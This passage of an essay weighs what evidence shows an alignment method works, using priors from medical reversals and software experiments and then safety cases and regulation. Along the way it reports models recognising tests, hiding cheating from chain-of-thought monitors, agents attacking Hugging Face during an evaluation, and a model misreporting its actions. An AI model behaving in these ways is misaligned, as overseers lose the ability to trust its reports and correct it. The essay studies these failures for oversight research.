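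People may not notice this loss, because adding detail to a story about a mechanism often makes it more convincing, even though each extra condition can only lower the probability that all of them hold. Wilde (2023), in *The EBM+ movement*, warns that a gripping story of this kind can discourage further investigation. One example is the grommet, a small valve that surgeons put in the eardrum to drain fluid from the middle ear. Researchers now think it does not help. Vague predictions depend on fewer conditions. For example, Stegenga mentions a class of drugs that affect many genes throughout the body, and one can be fairly sure that such a drug will have many side effects without knowing which.

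The links in a real argument are seldom independent. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the laboratory broadly understands how its model deceives, in which case each link has a 95% chance of holding. Otherwise each has a 20% chance. Any single link still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is now

$$0.8 \times 0.95^5 + 0.2 \times 0.2^5 \approx 0.62,$$

nearly double the figure for independent links. Dependence can also make things worse, for instance if a penalty strong enough to remove deception from one direction is more likely to push it into another. If nothing is known about how they depend on each other, five links at 80% are compatible with any probability from 0 to 80% for the whole chain.

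A method can also work for a reason its inventors did not think of, as batch normalisation apparently did. If the argument's chain of steps has a 33% chance of holding, and the method has a 10% chance of working when the chain fails, its overall chance of working is about 40%. If there are two independent chains, each with a 33% chance of holding, the chance that at least one holds is about 55%.

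Having more routes to an outcome makes it more likely when any one of them is enough, so a method that has to block every route is less likely to succeed as their number grows. Suppose a chatbot has 20 ways to deceive, and the penalty has a 95% chance of removing each one. If these outcomes are independent, it has a 36% chance of removing all 20. The true figure could be higher, because similar ways of deceiving would probably disappear or survive together. Even so, a high chance of removing each known way of deceiving gives much less assurance that the penalty will remove them all.

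### One test and three starting points

Suppose a test passes 80% of methods that work and 5% of methods that don't. The likelihood ratio of a pass is $0.80/0.05 = 16$. If 200 of 1,000 proposed methods work, 160 of those pass, along with 40 of the 800 that don't work. A method that passes therefore has an 80% chance of working. The table shows how this chance changes with the prior probability that a method works.

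| Before the test | After a pass | After a fail | After a pass, if half of failing methods pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 1% | 8% |
| 20% | 80% | 5% | 29% |
| 50% | 94% | 17% | 62% |

The last column covers a test that the model can recognise, so it often behaves well even when the method has failed. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. A mechanistic argument that justifies raising the probability from 5% to 20% multiplies the odds by 4.75, so it is stronger evidence than a pass on this test but weaker than a pass on the reliable one.

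Developers usually don't know which kind of test they have. If there is a one-in-five chance that the model recognises the test, failing methods pass 14% of the time on average:

$$0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.14.$$

The likelihood ratio falls to 5.7, so passing the test raises a 20% prior to only 59%. Good evidence that the model did not recognise the test would bring this back to 80%. Internal evidence may therefore be useful for checking a test even when it reveals little about whether the method works. Stegenga treats biased trials similarly, because each bias is another possible explanation for a good result.

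### How often do accepted treatments fail?

These calculations need a realistic prior. One source is the record of medical reversals, where a practice already in use turns out to be no better than an earlier or lesser treatment. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of articles in one leading journal. Of 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 reversed it, 138 reaffirmed it, and the rest were inconclusive.

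Later reviews found lower rates. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) counted 396 reversals among 3,017 randomised trials, or 13%. But 1,373 of those trials tested new practices, which could not count as reversals, so reversals made up 24% of the trials of established practices. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covers ten years of leading cancer journals, and its reversal rate depends just as much on which trials are in the denominator.

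| Review | Tests of established practices | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* | 495 | 64 | 13% |

A reversal does not mean that the practice was harmful, only that the trial found no advantage over the alternative.

New practices did much better in the review by Prasad and colleagues, where 756 of 981 articles (77%) found them superior to existing care. That rate is a poor prior for a new idea, because most ideas fail before they reach a leading journal. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) reports that only about 10% of drug programmes that enter clinical trials end in approval. All drugs that enter human trials have already shown efficacy in non-clinical models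 of the disease, according to *Advancing drug discovery using the power of the human genome*.

### What better evidence about a mechanism adds

Minikel and colleagues also came close to measuring how informative mechanistic evidence is. Most drugs act on a particular protein, and people are born with different variants of its gene. If some variants are associated with a higher or lower risk of the disease, that is evidence that the protein affects the disease. The researchers compared drug programmes with and without this kind of genetic evidence.

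Drug programmes supported by genetic evidence were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to go from the first clinical trials to approval. For diseases caused by a single gene, where the evidence is usually clearest, the figure was 3.7. The advantage was larger when researchers could be more confident that they had identified the right gene, but it hardly depended on how strongly the gene affected the disease.

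If 9% of programmes without genetic support succeed, a ratio of 2.6 means that about 23% of those with it do. Their odds of success would be about 3 times as high, but more than three-quarters of them would still fail. Genetic evidence strengthens the case that the protein affects the disease, but it doesn't show that a drug can change the protein safely or in time to help. The comparison also can't show how much a mechanistic argument raises the chance of success compared with having none, because nearly every drug programme starts with one.

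The size of the advantage depends on the trial data. Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, reproduced the original result with a ratio of 2.63, but got 1.52 when they combined several public sources of genetic and trial data. A single well-curated public source of trial data gave 2.92. They attribute the ratio of 1.52 mainly to the broad, less precise lists of diseases in the combined trial data.

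Most of the genetic evidence was discovered after the drug programmes had begun. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* therefore cautions that it is unclear how much choosing targets by their genetics would raise the success rate. However, *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) found that evidence from single-gene diseases did predict later successes. Choosing targets using the clearest genetic evidence therefore probably helps, but the benefit is less certain for other genetic evidence.

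### Software changes that should have helped

Software companies can test ideas quickly by randomly showing users either the old or the new version of a product. Kohavi (2012) reports that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measures they were meant to improve. Another third made no significant difference, and the last third made things significantly worse (Kohavi and Dmitriev, 2016). The success rate was lower at Microsoft's search engine, which earlier experiments had already improved (Bing, 2013). Kohavi also cites Google, where about 10% of some 12,000 experiments in 2009 led to business changes. Teams had built these features because they believed the features would be useful.

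*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) uses such success rates as priors. It discusses a published experiment in which 3 of 82 visitors to the old version of a website did what its owners wanted, such as making a purchase, compared with 12 of 75 visitors to the new version, an increase of 337% with a p-value of 0.009. But with so few visitors, the experiment had only about a 3% chance of detecting a realistic improvement. A useless change had a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better, so the likelihood ratio was only $0.03/0.025 = 1.2$. Even if a third of such ideas work, there is a 63% chance that the result was a false positive.

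An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement is 32 times as likely to show a significant improvement when an idea works as when it has no effect. If a third of ideas work, about 6% of the significant improvements will be false, and if a tenth work, about 22% will be. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* estimates that about 70% of the effects in 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform were truly zero, and that 18 to 25% of the results significant at the 5% level were false.

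### Who chose the cases?

The reviews of medical journals are a better guide than Howick's hand-picked failures because they count successes too, but researchers still chose which practices to test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 established practices are useless. Researchers doubt many of these and test 50 of them, but test only 45 of the 900 useful ones. More than half of the trials then end in a reversal, although only a tenth of the practices are useless.

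Choosing only the successes is just as misleading. Researchers registered more than 2,000 randomised trials of existing drugs against COVID-19. *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19* calculates that if none of the drugs worked, about 100 trials would give a positive result by chance. If 3% of the drugs worked and each trial of a working drug had an 80% chance of detecting its effect, about two-thirds of the positive results would be false. Alignment researchers face the same problem when AI agents try hundreds of methods and people look mainly at the best one.

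The medical and software rates may not carry over to alignment. A drug has to be safe and effective to be approved, whereas a software change only has to improve a metric. The claim that a method makes a model somewhat more honest is closer to the software case, while the claim that a model will not deceive anyone is more demanding than either. Alignment researchers can also repeat experiments cheaply and discard bad ideas early, so the ideas they keep should be better. But their tests may not measure the outcome they care about, and the model they finally use may differ from the one they tested.

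With those reservations, a prior of 10 to 30% seems reasonable that a new method will beat the simplest alternative. If a well-supported mechanism triples the odds, as in the drug data, 10% becomes 25% and 30% becomes 56%. The prior that a method makes a powerful model safe should be lower. These figures are guesses, but they are easier to defend than the 80 or 90% a reader might assign after a persuasive explanation.

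### The parachute argument

Smith and Pell pointed out in a 2003 *BMJ* article that nobody demands a randomised trial before using a parachute. People have since used the example to argue that a well-understood mechanism can be enough evidence that a method works, and Stegenga agrees in the case of parachutes. If the prior probability that a method works is 99.9%, a failed test with a likelihood ratio of 0.21 lowers it only to about 99.5%, and it would be sensible to suspect the test.

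Stegenga objects that few hypotheses resemble the claim that parachutes work. Well-established physics practically guarantees that a parachute slows a fall. Scientists rarely test claims that are almost certainly true or almost certainly false, so most claims they test have less extreme priors. People also know what happens to someone who falls from an aircraft without a parachute, so the evidence includes a comparison as well as a mechanism.

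Alignment methods rarely have these advantages. The proof that deleting a direction removes it from the activations is as certain as the physics of parachutes, but it is less certain that the model will then behave honestly. Finding a mechanism obvious is also not enough to justify a high prior, since many doctors found the case for antiarrhythmic drugs convincing.

### When is the evidence strong enough to act?

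The probability a developer needs depends on the consequences of a mistake. Suppose that using a method gains $B$ if it works and loses $L$ if it fails, compared with not using it. Using it is worthwhile on average if

$$p\,B > (1-p)\,L, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{L}{B+L}.$$

If the loss from using a method that fails equals the gain from using one that works, the probability that the method works has to exceed 50% to justify using it. That threshold rises to 99% if the loss is 99 times the gain. Raising the probability from 20% to 99% takes a likelihood ratio of about 400, and two independent passes on the reliable test give a combined ratio of only 256.

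Suppose we must decide whether to wait for a test before using a method. The method has a 50% chance of working and produces a gain of 10 if it does. The reliable test passes 80% of working methods and 5% of failing ones. The table gives the average result of each choice, before subtracting any loss from delay.

| Loss if the method fails | Use it now | Test it, and use it only if it passes |
|---|---|---|
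| 90 (irreversible harm) | −40 | 1.75 |
| 5 (developers can undo the mistake) | 2.5 | 3.9 |

When developers can undo a mistake, testing adds only 1.4, so they should use the method at once if waiting would lose more than that. When the harm is irreversible, even a large loss from waiting does not justify using the method untested. If that loss is more than 1.75, the best choice is not to use the method at all. If the model could recognise the test, a pass would raise the probability that the method works to only 62%, well short of the 90% needed here.

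Decisions that look reversible can still do harm. Early in the pandemic, the FDA authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine, an existing malaria drug, against COVID-19. The first positive results came from small, biased studies, and larger trials later contradicted them. The FDA withdrew the authorisation, but *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19* warns that such reversals can create false hope and weaken trust in drug agencies.

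In alignment, the loss if a method fails also depends on what the developer uses it for. If the developer would release a model anyway, adding a safeguard with a 20% chance of working can make sense, as long as the safeguard does little damage and nobody relaxes other precautions because of it. But 20% is far too low if the model would be too dangerous to release without the safeguard, because failure could then be catastrophic.

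## What evidence do developers and regulators accept today?

A developer deciding whether to release a powerful model has to combine test results with internal evidence and mechanistic arguments of uneven quality. In 2026 leading companies began to set out this reasoning in safety cases and similar reports. Laws in Europe and California require them to document how they assess risks, but largely let them choose which evidence to use.

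### How a safety case is built

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of the most capable AI systems should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

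A safety case starts with a claim about a particular use and divides it into smaller claims. It gives evidence for each, along with an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. Suppose a bank wants the chatbot from the invented example to answer customers' questions. The main claim might be that the chatbot's lies will not cause customers serious losses.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What the argument must add |
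|---|---|---|
| The chatbot rarely lies | No lies in 3,000 test conversations | Real conversations resemble the test ones |
| Training did not just hide the lying | New probes find no other deception direction | The probes would have found one |
| A monitor catches most remaining lies | It caught 90% of planted lies | Real lies are about as easy to catch |
| A missed lie does limited harm | The chatbot cannot move money | Customers can undo decisions based on a lie |

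Test results and internal evidence belong in the middle column. Mechanistic arguments mostly belong in the last column, where they connect a measurement to the claim. A safety case makes these connections easier for a critic to find but doesn't strengthen them.

It also shows how the safeguards combine. If the 3,000 conversations are independent, the 95% upper bound on the share with a lie is about 0.1%. A monitor that catches 90% of lies would reduce the bound on the share with an undetected lie to about 0.01%. But the lies that survive training may be unusually subtle, and if the monitor catches only half of them, that bound is about 0.05%.

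Safety cases can also give false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and that they treated the case as paperwork and missed the danger.

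### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 29 September 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model receives rewards for completing tasks. They do not cover deployment. They have three parts:

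- **Alignment training:** developers remove tasks that reward cheating, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and set limits on evaluation awareness that can block a run.
- **Containment:** developers repeatedly attack their own sandboxes (isolated computing environments) using partly trained versions of the model.
- **Monitoring:** a live system looks for misaligned actions, alerts a person on call and can pause the run automatically. Developers store records of what agents did so that nobody can alter them.

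Some advice from developers rests on mechanistic arguments about incentives. For example, OpenAI recommends that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, because a model that loses reward for writing about cheating may stop writing about it and continue to cheat. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had already tested this argument in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*. They penalised a model for writing about cheating in its chain of thought. With enough training, the model still cheated, but its chain of thought no longer revealed that it intended to. The argument and the experiment together support the recommendation better than either would alone.

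OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

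OpenAI relies on different evidence at each of these stages. During training it cannot yet count on the model's alignment, so it depends more on sandboxes and monitoring. It can test a sandbox by having its strongest models try to escape, without knowing those models' goals. Failed escapes are evidence only about the attacks the models tried. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and it now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

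### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had or hadn't taken. She said it was also worse at asking permission before going ahead with tasks, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

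Behavioural tests were enough for this decision because they can show that a model misreports its actions, whatever the mechanism. OpenAI could also compare the results with those of the previous model and see that the problem had grown.

The decision was probably easier than some future ones will be. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons for it. OpenAI's decision about a model that customers want but that fails a safety test would be more informative.

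OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base model with more reinforcement learning. This is sensible, but repeated attempts make a pass less convincing if the tests stay the same. If each faulty version has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passes is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%.$$

### Why Anthropic rates misalignment risk as low

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and refers to the company's August risk report for the reasoning. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the August report covers events only up to 15 July, more than two months before Opus 5.5 came out. The August report's main argument concerns Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, so it applies to Opus 5.5 only if the new model is similar enough to them or has passed enough tests of its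 own.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is organised like a safety case, with eight main claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without being noticed. Another is that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone undiscovered. Anthropic gives four reasons for this:

1. Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests it is unlikely.
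2. Experience with deliberately training models to be misaligned suggests it is somewhat unlikely.
3. The training processes used for these models are somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
4. The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

The third reason is a mechanistic argument about training, and Anthropic states it more cautiously than the fourth, which rests on testing the models. The conclusion is stronger than any of the four reasons, which is legitimate if they are reasonably independent. But a model that could hide misalignment well might defeat several of them at once. Suppose two lines of evidence are each five times as likely if a model is sound as if it is misaligned. Together they give a likelihood ratio of 25. If there is a 10% chance that a misaligned model could fool both, the ratio falls to

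$$\frac{1}{0.9 \times \frac{1}{25} + 0.1} \approx 7.$$

Much therefore depends on the first claim, about covert capabilities. The report acknowledges that these capabilities might be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than Anthropic believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

The rating had recently been "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic changed the rating because of how models had behaved, without needing to understand their internals.

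The main new evidence on Opus 5.5 is an automated behavioural audit with roughly 2,000 scenarios, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best scores of any so far and was much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or outside its limits. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to the audit.

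Anthropic uses internal evidence mainly to check such audits. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge model scores how strongly the internal readings link awareness of a test to a particular choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Cheema (2026) reports that 36% of Opus 5.5's transcripts and 43% of the later Mythos 5.2's scored at least 6 out of 10, the level at which awareness supposedly shaped a substantive choice. Cheema criticises the Mythos 5.2 card for barely estimating how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, a good audit score is hard to interpret.

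*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one of Anthropic's newer tools. It consists of one language model trained to describe an activation in ordinary language and another trained to reconstruct the activation from that description. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention being tested. As with SAEs, training rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee that a description is true, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. AI agents with the tool also beat baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

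Outside checks on alignment were limited. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 for ten business days, but it studied the model's effect on AI research and did not assess whether the model had particular alignment properties. METR wrote the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) set a precedent for a broader check by publishing an independent METR review alongside their own conclusions in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. A trust that helps govern Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the August report, but according to Mowshowitz it had not.

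METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that outside evaluators study incidents inside a company and ask whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. A final behavioural audit can easily miss such suppression.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act sets extra duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 55, they must evaluate their models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The article does not specify or require probes, activation patching or any other internal evidence, though a developer could include these as state-of-the-art methods.

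The EU's voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers can meet these duties. Under the code, developers explain in a report why a model's systemic risks are acceptable and state conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This report is close to a safety case, although the developer chooses most of the evidence.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Before releasing a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe any role outside evaluators played. They generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The law doesn't require evidence from a model's internals or an independent audit. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

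An auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own framework has to accept that framework's choice of evidence. If the framework relies on an evaluation that the model can recognise as a test, the auditor may confirm that the company ran it correctly but learn little about the model.

Companies are already writing documents to match these laws. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU code. The framework covers released models and, in some cases, internal use where a model might circumvent oversight.

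OpenAI has also proposed stronger standards. It wants "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI believes such standards would not automatically mean licences or mandatory review before release.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a later plan that goes further. Under this plan, by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, companies would have to show adequate safeguards before their models crossed certain capability limits. For the first limit, the evidence would focus on whether people can monitor the model. The plan leaves open who would enforce the limits.

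OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that comes next at position $i$, its perplexity over $n$ tokens is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right).$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that they miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, so the company proposes to combine perplexity with other evaluations.

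### A proposal to require evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 governance instruments, including laws, voluntary codes and company frameworks. They compared the evidence each one seems to need with the access outside evaluators normally have. Only Singapore's testing framework was rated partly green, because many of its claims concern measurable things such as bias and robustness. Sixteen instruments were rated amber, meaning that better access could close the gap. Three were rated red, and one, a United Nations resolution, received no colour.

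These ratings depend heavily on interpretation. Seth and Sankarapu rate SB 53 red partly because they think its risk reports depend on a developer being able to show that a model has no hidden objectives. The law requires developers to assess and describe catastrophic risks, including loss of control, which is different from proving that a model has no hidden objectives. SB 53 also allows civil penalties of up to \$1 million per violation, although Seth and Sankarapu write that it dropped them. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal text.

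Their broader point does not depend on the colours. In their view, claims that a model has no hidden objective or will not deceive need internal evidence, which outside evaluators rarely get the access to produce. Seth and Sankarapu propose adding three kinds of evidence to existing voluntary arrangements, and give the example of a claim that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons:

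- a linear probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt calls for refusal, with an AUC of at least 0.95
- activation patching that identifies components whose removal makes refusals much rarer, by at least 1.5 standard deviations
- a comparison showing that the relevant direction or circuit appeared during safety training.

An outside evaluator would reproduce each result inside a secure computing environment, so the developer would not have to hand over the weights. The parties would agree on a computing budget in advance, such as one day on a single H100 chip. An independent body would set minimum thresholds, and the evaluator would publish the outcome even if it could not reproduce the results.

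The pilot is well designed to check whether a developer's internal evidence is real, but it is less clear that the evidence would support the claims that most need it. Behavioural tests can largely measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests. The pilot excludes claims without a property that evaluators can check on held-out examples, and nobody has a reliable set of examples of unknown hidden objectives. A probe can also pass the threshold on familiar lies and fail on other kinds, as happened in earlier tests.

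Seth and Sankarapu accept that interpretability cannot yet close the gap. They hope that agreement among three methods will make errors less likely, but all three could examine the same direction and miss a second mechanism. They also warn that developers might train models to produce convincing probe results. Secure reproduction is feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but full activation patching is not feasible for the largest models. If the pilot fails, Seth and Sankarapu want governments to narrow the safety claims that developers are asked to support. This would at least prevent a law from demanding proof that nobody can provide.

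### Approving a drug on a surrogate

Drug regulators have a formal way to act on incomplete evidence. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious condition if it improves a surrogate outcome that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial doesn't confirm it. The system grew out of the HIV epidemic, when many patients would have lost their only chance of treatment if they had to wait for trials that measured deaths.

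Patients with Alzheimer's disease have deposits of a protein called amyloid in their brains. Many researchers thought amyloid helped cause the disease, so removing it should slow patients' decline. The drug aducanumab clearly removed amyloid, but its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed unlikely to show a benefit. When more data came in, one trial showed 22% less decline at the high dose and the other showed no benefit.

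None of the FDA's outside advisers voted that the favourable trial was adequate evidence that aducanumab worked. The FDA nevertheless granted accelerated approval in June 2021 because the drug reduced amyloid. Brain scans had shown swelling or bleeding in about 40% of patients on the high dose, though many had no symptoms. The FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to complete a trial testing whether the drug worked. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024, citing other priorities, and ended the trial, so that question was never clearly answered.

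Lecanemab, which also removes amyloid, received accelerated approval in January 2023. Its confirmatory trial, with 1,795 participants, had already finished. After 18 months, patients on the drug had worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale, compared with 1.66 on placebo. The FDA granted full approval that July. The difference of 0.45 points is statistically significant, but doctors disagree about whether patients would notice it. Brain swelling occurred in 12.6% of patients on the drug, compared with 1.7% on placebo.

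Lecanemab's success gives some support to the argument that removing amyloid helps, but it did not justify the earlier decision to approve aducanumab. Two drugs can affect the same surrogate and still differ in their benefits and harms. A confirmatory trial also has to happen soon enough to matter, and since late 2022 the FDA has had explicit power to require that the trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

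An equivalent for AI might allow limited use of a model based on audit scores, with a deadline for evidence from real use and a rule for withdrawing the model. This would work badly for a model whose weights are public, because nobody can recall every copy. A confirming study that takes years could also finish after users have moved to a different model.

### How much evidence should regulation need?

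*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demanding strong evidence of harm before regulating can delay rules that are already needed. AI companies control much of the access researchers need to study their systems, and they have an interest in the results. Tobacco companies exploited a similar situation for decades by calling for more research on smoking. Casper and colleagues therefore want early regulation to produce evidence, for instance by requiring companies to register models, document risks, report incidents and allow outside scrutiny.

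Critics reply that rules based on weak evidence can target the wrong risks, impose costs that only the largest companies can afford, and remain in force after researchers discover the mistake. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) argues that policy should rest on a better scientific understanding of AI's risks. But it also calls on governments to help produce that understanding, so the two sides agree on much of what to do first. They disagree more sharply over costly restrictions, such as refusing permission to release a model.

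When it is unclear whether a model is safe, requiring strong evidence delays its release if developers must show that it is safe, but allows the release if regulators must show that it is dangerous. Drug companies normally have to show that a new drug is safe and effective before they can sell it, whereas SB 53 lets developers release a model after publishing their own assessment. An incident-reporting rule does little harm if the suspected danger turns out not to exist, so it needs much weaker evidence than a ban does.
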